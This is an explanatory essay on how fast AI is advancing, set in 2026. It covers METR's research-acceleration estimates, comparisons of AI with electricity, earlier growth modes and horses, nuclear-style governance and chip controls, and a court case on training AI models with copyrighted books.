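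In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. Part of the apparent change in growth rate would then be a jump. METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

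Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out their explanation, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Progress in public models is a useful check on whether AI has doubled the pace of research at leading companies. The trend line in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, while Epoch's index of the best public models was still rising by about 16 points a year in September 2026. Anthropic's index may not use quite the same units as Epoch's, and METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. But if the pace of research has doubled, Epoch's index should rise noticeably faster as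 the companies release those models.

Even people with inside access disagree about how far AI has progressed. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

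### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace is a change of rate. For progress to keep accelerating without other help, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose every generation of AI makes research s times as fast, while the next equal improvement takes d times as much work. If the first generation takes T₁ months, generation n takes

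Tₙ = T₁ · (d / s)^(n−1)

With T₁ = 12, s = 1.5 and d = 2 (invented numbers), successive generations take 12, 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps a great deal. With s = 2 and d = 1.5, they take 12, 9 and about 7 months, and any number of generations would fit into 48 months unless something else, such as a chip shortage, caused delays.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration. METR's assessment two months later is consistent with that judgment, because AI could speed up research once and then leave it at a faster but constant pace.

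Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the view that labour is useless without more computing power, since the pace roughly doubled without being stopped by such a limit. But he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could plausibly slow progress later. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

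### Real research tasks

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside the companies that build it. Google and OpenAI have published success rates for tasks their staff gave to AI. From these he calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that combine the ECI with METR's graph give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

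Some of this gap comes from METR's use of people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert might work up to ten times as fast, but that can't account for a factor of 33 or 41. The gap looks smaller at a 50 percent success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50 percent horizon was probably between two and three hours. METR's lower limit of 16 hours for Mythos is only five to eight times as long, though newer models would probably score higher.

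Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. The company's figures show faster progress on longer tasks. Agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. The length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. This could reflect better agents, changes in the work that researchers choose to give them, or both. Success rates also vary widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

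The 80 percent horizon matters more for recursive self-improvement, because an AI working without people would have to complete many tasks in a row. If it has an 80 percent chance of completing each of ten tasks and nobody corrects its failures, it will complete all ten only 11 percent of the time. Naam's figures therefore give good reason to doubt that AI can yet run a research programme alone. But at 98 percent per task, the chance of completing all ten is 82 percent, so a gradual gain in reliability could make long projects possible quite suddenly.

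## How well do comparisons with past technologies forecast AI?

AI's test scores have risen quickly, but nobody can tell from them what will happen to jobs or economic growth, so forecasters often turn to history. Electricity took decades to change factories, the Industrial Revolution made economies grow many times faster, and tractors replaced most working horses. People have used all these cases to forecast AI's effects, and the forecasts differ too much to all be right about the same period.

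### Electricity

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they saw AI as a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, like electricity, the car and the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades. In a set of slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages.

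| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | A code editor with built-in AI | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Adoption | Individuals learn to use the products | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
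| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Software tailored to each person | Economic indicators |

Suppose, hypothetically, that the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years, or 30 years in all. If the first stage, invention, became ten times as fast, the whole process would still take more than 28 years. David showed that factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to need similar changes before they gain much from AI.

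They also think that slow adoption holds back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which put nobody at risk. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could let them drive in harder conditions only after they were safe enough in easier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that each generation of cars needed road trials to collect the data for training the next.

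Early figures on use fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours involved it. Assuming people got 25 percent more done while using it, labour productivity rose by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

### Is AI abnormal?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the comparison. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had cited a hospital program that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases as an example of why institutions are slow to trust AI with serious decisions. AI Futures Project answers that doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to buy something better,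 citing a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many use it, how often or for what. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 percent of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11 percent a year earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. The 12 percent and 76 percent figures measure different things, and neither shows how often doctors follow the advice.

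A more important disagreement is about why electricity was slow to spread. People had to plan new factories and teach workers to run them, because a motor could do neither. But a company could give a sufficiently capable AI a job much as it would a new employee, without rebuilding anything. AI Futures Project thinks chatbots have already spread unusually fast because people can consult them as a lawyer consults a paralegal. If AI could also reorganise the workplace, the cause of electricity's long delay would no longer apply, and the comparison would fail because the two technologies differ in kind.

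Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. In November 2025, they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

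The *AI 2027* team's median estimates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than the dates they gave in April. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If people can learn from so little experience, the decades that self-driving cars needed may only reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns.

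Neither side is forecasting a jump. AI Futures Project says that its curves are continuous but very steep, so the dispute is about how fast change will come and whether AI is a new kind of technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related criticism, accepting that the effects of AI may arrive gradually but denying that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, because people can adopt a new kind of technology slowly.

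In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan clarified how far their comparison extends, in reply to Thompson, who had agreed with them about jobs but considered AI's risks abnormal. They said their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether new capabilities help attackers more than defenders. Attackers can use a new capability without first reorganising a company. The history of electricity is therefore no reason to expect misuse to develop slowly, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that it is.

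### What would count against the electricity comparison?

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They describe this claim as weak enough to seem almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. That is consistent, but it makes their framework hard to test. Their forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy is easier to check, but it is too early to do so.

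Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. In February 2026, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were still answering a survey about when AI would beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the published summary differed greatly from the full report. Narayanan and Kapoor have since noted that better AI may also improve the human teams' tools, which makes their prediction harder to refute. If the teams can use the same AI, it could become far better at forecasting without ever beating them by much.

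A similar prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not clearly refute this, because donors may not think giving is against their interests.

One of the joint statement's expectations already looks doubtful. Both sides wrote that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues sharply criticised the claim because Google had released neither the code nor the instructions, which ran to many thousands of lines. But they also saw mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

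Both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical proofs of 2026 may count against this prediction, depending on whether mathematics is a science and how much help an "independent" discoverer can have.

### Earlier accelerations of growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady exponential growth based on hunting, farming and then industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a factor of a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

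Hanson had given a more cautious version two years earlier in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998). He wrote that the world economy was doubling every 15 years and might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. Growth exactly a hundred times as fast as the 15-year rate would double output every 55 days.

A mode that multiplies output by a factor F lasts for

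duration = doubling time · log₂ F

If the economy doubles every 15 years, a growth mode lasts 115 years if it ends after 200-fold growth and 135 years if it ends after 500-fold growth. Hanson thought the present mode had lasted about a century by 1998, so on these figures it should end between about 2013 and 2033. More than half of that period has passed without a new mode, though his own deadline is later, about 2048.

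Ordinary growth today is weaker evidence against Hanson than it may seem. In one version of his model, world output is the sum of the output from each growth mode, so a new mode can grow almost unnoticed inside a larger economy. Suppose a new mode makes up 0.01 percent of output and doubles every 55 days. It would raise the world's growth rate only from about 4.7 to 4.75 percent a year, but in two years it would be about as large as the rest of the economy.

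In the other version, the modes interact. Hanson found that farming replaced hunting, whereas industry complemented farming, which made the transition to industry smoother. If AI mostly complements people's work, then by the same reasoning its arrival should be smoother too.

The weakness of Hanson's argument is that three modes provide only two transitions, which on their own are too few to predict how fast the next mode would be. Suppose one new mode was 50 times as fast as its predecessor and the other 200 times (invented numbers). The typical ratio is 100. But if the ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next transition runs from a mode 42,000 times slower to one 420 million times faster.

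There may not have been two separate transitions. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says it is undisputed that growth has been by far the fastest since the Industrial Revolution, but that this could result from continuous acceleration instead of a new mode. If growth was accelerating all along, the gaps between Hanson's modes may depend on where he chose to divide the curve.

Later economists have therefore looked for a mechanism that would make growth accelerate again. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* points to the possibility that AI could replace human labour. A company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI could do the work instead, more capital would produce more output, which people could invest in still more capital. Explosive growth in these models usually means world output growing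 by more than 30 percent a year, and so doubling in under three years.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the result depends on a "knife edge". If machines do all the work, output can be written as

Y = A · K^α

where K is capital, A is the level of technology and α measures how much output rises when capital does. If people invest a fixed share s of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate

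s · A · K^(α − 1)

When α is exactly 1, K disappears from this formula and growth is steady. Growth eventually slows if α is even slightly below 1, and speeds up without limit if α is slightly above 1.

This is a good objection to forecasts about the distant future, but it matters less over a few decades. Suppose capital is growing by 30 percent a year and α is 0.9. Capital's growth rate will halve only after the stock has grown about a thousandfold. The more serious doubt is whether AI will replace nearly all human labour, including the physical work of building power stations and chip factories.

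Coefficient Giving also argues that because growth has sped up greatly before, and nobody fully understands why, we should assign some probability to its happening again. This seems reasonable, but without fully understanding the cause, we can't say how large that probability is. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth had so far been average.

### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that machines might do to workers what tractors had done to horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) applies the usual measure of labour productivity, output per worker, to farms that were replacing their horses. If a farm goes from ten horses to two and its harvest stays the same, output per horse rises fivefold, although the remaining horses are no stronger. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers' jobs are safe. In *The Long-Term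 Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role in production would shrink as that of horses had.

American unemployment had passed 10 percent in 1982, which made his warning seem timely. Unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that median real wages haven't fallen, though they have hardly risen since 1979.

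Tractors show why workers fared better than horses. About 13 million Americans worked on farms in 1910, or 14 percent of the population. A century later, about 6 million did, or 2 percent. Machines had displaced both people and horses from farms, but the people could do many other kinds of work that tractors couldn't.

For a long time, horses also found new work. From about 1750, a horse on an English canal could pull 50 times as much as one with a cart. This made transport cheaper, so people sent more goods, and the large drop in demand for horses that some observers expected did not happen. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses still carried passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851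 and 1901.

In 1901, a forecaster who had studied how earlier machines affected horses would have concluded that new machines create work for them. But the internal combustion engine could eventually do almost everything a horse did, and by 1960 the number of American horses had fallen 85 percent from its peak. Likewise, the new jobs that followed earlier automation can't settle whether people will keep theirs. Those machines left people with other work they did better than the machines, and the outcome this time depends on whether AI does the same.

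Economists often answer with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better at everything, it pays to let people do the work at which they are least far behind. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why this didn't save the horse. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or carry 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is a ton carried for a mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. A farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and rents out any spare capacity for transport. With the tractor alone, ploughing takes three-fifths of the day and leaves time for 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time for 30. The horse is worth keeping only if

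10 · p > c

where p is the price of a ton-mile and c is the daily cost of keeping the horse. At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in a dollar a day, so a farmer who spends $1.50 a day on it will sell it. Comparative advantage tells the farmer which job to give the horse, but not whether the job will pay for its keep.

The same could happen to people if AI became cheap enough. When machines took over muscle work, people could still turn to brain work, and *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* asks what would be left for human brains if AI took over that too. Narayanan expects much future work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. This would be new work, like the jobs horses found at railway stations, and it would last only as long as people did it better than AI.

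Unlike horses, people can also own the machines, vote to tax them and choose to deal with other people instead. These advantages could protect people's incomes even if wages fell, so Leontief's comparison is better evidence about the demand for labour than about human welfare.

Horses also disappeared slowly. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor but no horses or mules. A machine can replace nearly all of a group's labour and still take decades to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace of change even if Leontief is right about where it leads.

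So far, there is little sign of a general collapse in the demand for workers. In May 2026 Thompson cited American unemployment below 5 percent and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But particular groups can lose work without it showing in the overall figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience made up only 7 percent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. Some of the forecasters surveyed thought AI would help keep this share low, while others pointed to the wider economy.

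### Extrapolation and analogy

The institute's surveys also show that experts can badly underestimate AI's capabilities. In late 2025 it asked a panel to predict the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because there were only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one and together had solved three, while GPT-5.2 solved five. But the programming result fits a pattern, because experts had also underestimated progress on three other tests, according to a paper the institute released in September 2025.

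*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts are for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement among the experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median leaves out much of the range of outcomes they consider possible.

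People who expected rapid progress have forecast AI capabilities better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, which suggests that paying customers took up AI faster than the forecasters expected. They also overestimated public attention to AI.

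Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a similar record with his 2021 forecast for the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects were generally in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, its authors reported that events had moved about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17 percent as much as the scenario had called for at that point. The second shortfall matters more because most of the later events in the scenario depend on AI accelerating AI research.

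Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known mistake of this kind in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Radiology has kept growing, and forecasters expect it to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have identified a capability at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, Hinton's main error was to predict the job's future from the technology's capabilities.

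| Forecast | Subject | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 2025: AI will score 14 percent on hard programming problems in 2026 | Capability | Far too low |
| Joint statement, 2025: AI may match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Capability | On course |
| Hinton, 2016: hospitals will soon need no new radiologists | Jobs | Wrong |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: AI will take decades to transform the economy | Diffusion | Consistent with the evidence, but too early to judge |
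| Leontief, 1983: workers' role will shrink as horses' did | Jobs | It has not happened, but too early to rule out |
| Hanson, 1998: world output may double in four years or less by about 2048 | Growth | No sign of it, but too early to judge |

These results are not a fair test of extrapolation against analogy. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians combine people who reasoned in different ways, and its experts may have underestimated AI because they extended a trend too cautiously, not because they compared AI with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned from analogy about the economy, yet they agreed with *AI 2027* that AI would master most existing tests. Still, people who extended recent trends have generally predicted AI's abilities well and society's response badly. Comparisons with earlier technologies have so far been a better guide to jobs and productivity, although two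 or three years of data are hardly enough to confirm a forecast about decades.

Forecasters still disagree widely about what comes next. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is 15 to 20 years later than the dates the *AI 2027* team gave in their joint statement, though the definitions differ. If strong AGI is in wide use by 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong by their own standard. If it isn't, the comparison with electricity will have passed its first serious test, but Leontief's comparison of workers to horses could still be a good guide to what happens later.

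## What happens when AI policy is borrowed from earlier technologies?

Governments have to decide what to regulate before they know which comparison with the past is right, and many proposals start from rules written for earlier technologies. For the most dangerous kinds of AI, the usual model is nuclear technology. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as an example.

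### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works mainly about AI's risks or governance, and excluded those that barely discussed a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. These criteria probably excluded critics who simply called the comparison useless, so the review can't show how many researchers find it useful.

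Some works study early attempts to control the atomic bomb, including Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret. Others look to the Cold War for ways to keep rival powers from attacking each other. Many propose international agencies or treaties. A newer group borrows safety rules from nuclear power, such as requiring operators to show that they are keeping certain risks below a set level.

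Critics often object that AI is too different from nuclear technology because it has uses across the whole economy, consists largely of software, and is built by private companies. Hatz replies that even without a close likeness, the comparison can provide concepts for thinking about rivalry between states and warnings about what fails, and can make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

Her example of a borrowed concept is "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, no country tries to dominate the others with superintelligent AI, because its rivals could sabotage the computers it needs. The comparison is useful here partly because it shows which conditions to check. Nuclear deterrence works only if each side knows it could not escape retaliation, so the AI version requires countries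 to notice a rival's project in time and be able to stop it.

Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the American bomb project as an example of a warning. Some people propose leaving most work on AI safety until just before companies build very powerful AI. Ord rejects this because the spies got through even the security at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. He expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, leaving the leading team little time for safety work before its rivals catch up.

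Ord's warning applies to AI only if secrets leak for similar reasons in both cases, though AI doesn't have to resemble a bomb. A warning can therefore fail like any other analogy. Only the third purpose needs almost no similarity, since a bold proposal from 1946 can inspire another one for a very different technology.

### From uranium to chips

The physics of the atomic bomb has been widely known for decades, but a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's rough measure of what a first bomb would take is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These materials are hard to produce, and inspectors can weigh them and detect their radiation. Governments can therefore limit the spread of bombs by controlling the materials.

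Advocates of "compute governance" want to apply the same reasoning to AI. Methods for training a model are easy to copy, but the largest models also need huge numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If governments tracked who bought the chips, they could tell who was able to train the most powerful models, and could block sales to some buyers.

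O'Keefe (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review, turned this into a plan called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs such as chips from countries that did not join.

The plan depends on chips having the properties that make uranium and plutonium controllable, and they have only some of them.

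| Property | Bomb material | Advanced chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Yes, while few companies can make them | No, because anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Countable | Yes, by weight | Yes, one by one | No |
| Detectable | Yes, by its radiation | Less easily, since chips give off no radiation | Hardly at all |
| Needed in a minimum amount set by physics | Yes | No, because better methods need fewer chips | Does not apply |

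Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls. AI Frontiers also expects Chinese companies to learn to make such chips themselves, because the controls give them a strong reason to try.

The last row of the table may matter even more. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't halve every year, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI may fall quickly as methods improve. If a model needs N₀ chips today and the requirement halves every h years, then after t years it needs

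N = N₀ · 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train and the number needed halves every year (both numbers are invented). Training it would take about 3,100 chips after five years and fewer than 100 after ten. A government could easily miss so few. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but are unlikely to prevent it for good. A delay could still be valuable if people used the time to prepare defences.

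Supporters of chip controls recognise many of these limits. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of a trained model. Anyone who obtains the model's file can skip the training, whereas stealing a bomb provides only one bomb. Sastry and colleagues therefore borrow the general idea of controlling an input rather than the details of nuclear rules. Baker (2023) is more hopeful. After studying how countries checked compliance with nuclear treaties, he argued that checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early.

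### From the Baruch Plan to an AI agency

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of the raw materials for nuclear energy and the sole right to carry out dangerous nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose study is also in Hatz's review, found that the shock of the bomb had made people take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

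The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a much more modest role. It helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't diverting material to weapons. Under a 1968 treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues think this treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

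Fewer countries built nuclear weapons than many people had feared. President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten that have ever built them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The IAEA was only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on a powerful ally for protection.

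An agency that did the same job for AI would need something to inspect, and chips are the best candidate. The agency would also have to tell peaceful uses from dangerous ones. Nuclear inspectors can do this partly by measuring enrichment, because most power stations run on uranium that is not enriched nearly enough for a bomb. AI has no such measure, since the same model may find a flaw in a program for an engineer who wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to exploit it.

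The IAEA also benefited from wide agreement about the danger, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of an AI catastrophe lacked the same detail and rigour, and doubted that the public would ever fear AI in the same way. Finally, the IAEA deals mainly with governments, whereas private companies lead AI development.

An agency could avoid some of these problems by inspecting the companies themselves. AI Frontiers has published a proposal for the United States and China to verify a slowdown in AI by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major companies. This would depend less on counting chips, but it would work only while a few known companies were ahead of everyone else.

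The failure of the Baruch Plan may apply to AI better than the success of the IAEA does. The plan failed less because of uranium than because of how governments react when a rival asks them to accept a weaker position, and a country outside the Chips for Peace club could object for the same reason. But this was only one failure, and Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about national sovereignty.

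### Is AI all or nothing?

AI Frontiers objects that the value of nuclear weapons depends on whether a country has them at all, since even a crude, old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI depends on how good it is, as with engines or aircraft carriers. If this is right, a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would try to stop countries from crossing a threshold that AI doesn't have.

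The article concedes one exception. Superintelligence, if anyone can build it, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so be all or nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their deterrence scheme for this case, so the objection weakens their proposal much less than it weakens a general ban on the spread of AI.

Gradual improvement can also reach a threshold, as it did when planes became able to cross the Atlantic. If each new model gives slightly better advice on making a biological weapon, the danger may arrive suddenly, with the first model whose advice is good enough to work. A rule aimed at that ability could make sense even though AI's value in general has no such threshold.

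Having nuclear weapons is also less all-or-nothing than it looks. Blackett's argument about a war with Russia depended on how many bombs America had. AI Frontiers cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much a first bomb matters. But Iran had no bomb, so the strikes also show governments reacting to degrees of progress toward one.

Hatz responds to such objections more generally by arguing that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That is true, but it concedes the critics' main point, that governments have good reason not to copy a treaty that divides the world into countries that have AI and countries that don't.

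### Four precedents

Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. He concluded that none of them fits AI as a whole, but that each has lessons for AI with certain characteristics.

| Precedent | How people governed it | When it is relevant to AI |
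|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Governments monitored materials, tests and missiles | AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical things that inspectors can monitor |
| The internet | The US government paid for early research and left the standards to engineers and companies | AI poses little risk to safety or national security |
| Encryption | The US government restricted exports | AI is dangerous but easy to develop, and this case is mainly a warning |
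| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments and agreed on rules | AI is dangerous but easy to develop, and researchers agree about the risks |

The warning from encryption is especially relevant to AI because encryption software, like a trained AI model, is easy to copy. For about two decades the American government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies generally couldn't sell it abroad unless they kept a spare key for the authorities. Foreigners who really wanted strong encryption still got it, while American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Some products included deliberately weak encryption for export, which left security flaws that experts were still finding in 2023. The government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996.

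Efforts to govern genetic engineering have both succeeded and failed. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that they might create dangerous microbes. They voluntarily stopped some experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

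Vermeer points out that the earlier researchers were a small group with a narrow technical question about safety. Editing human embryos involved more people, more money and ethical questions on which people disagreed. AI looks more like embryo editing. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and even many of its signers ignored it.

Vermeer's conditions are more useful than a search for the single best comparison because they show what would make each comparison fail. But AI can move from one row of the table to another. Nuclear-style controls may suit a model that only a few companies can afford to train today. If training it takes 100 chips in ten years, as in the invented example above, the same controls may work no better than the restrictions on encryption. Governments that borrow from nuclear policy therefore also need a plan for when the chips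 stop being scarce.

The four cases also leave out other plausible models. AI Frontiers favors bodies that set standards for widely used products and services, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

### Schoolchildren in court

Judges have to make comparisons because they decide new cases partly by comparing them with earlier ones. In June 2025, two judges on the same federal court in California disagreed about whether training AI on books is like teaching children to write. Both cases depended on fair use, a rule that lets people copy copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market.

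In Bartz v. Anthropic, a group of authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. They argued that this was like using books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid the training. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reprints long passages of his ruling.

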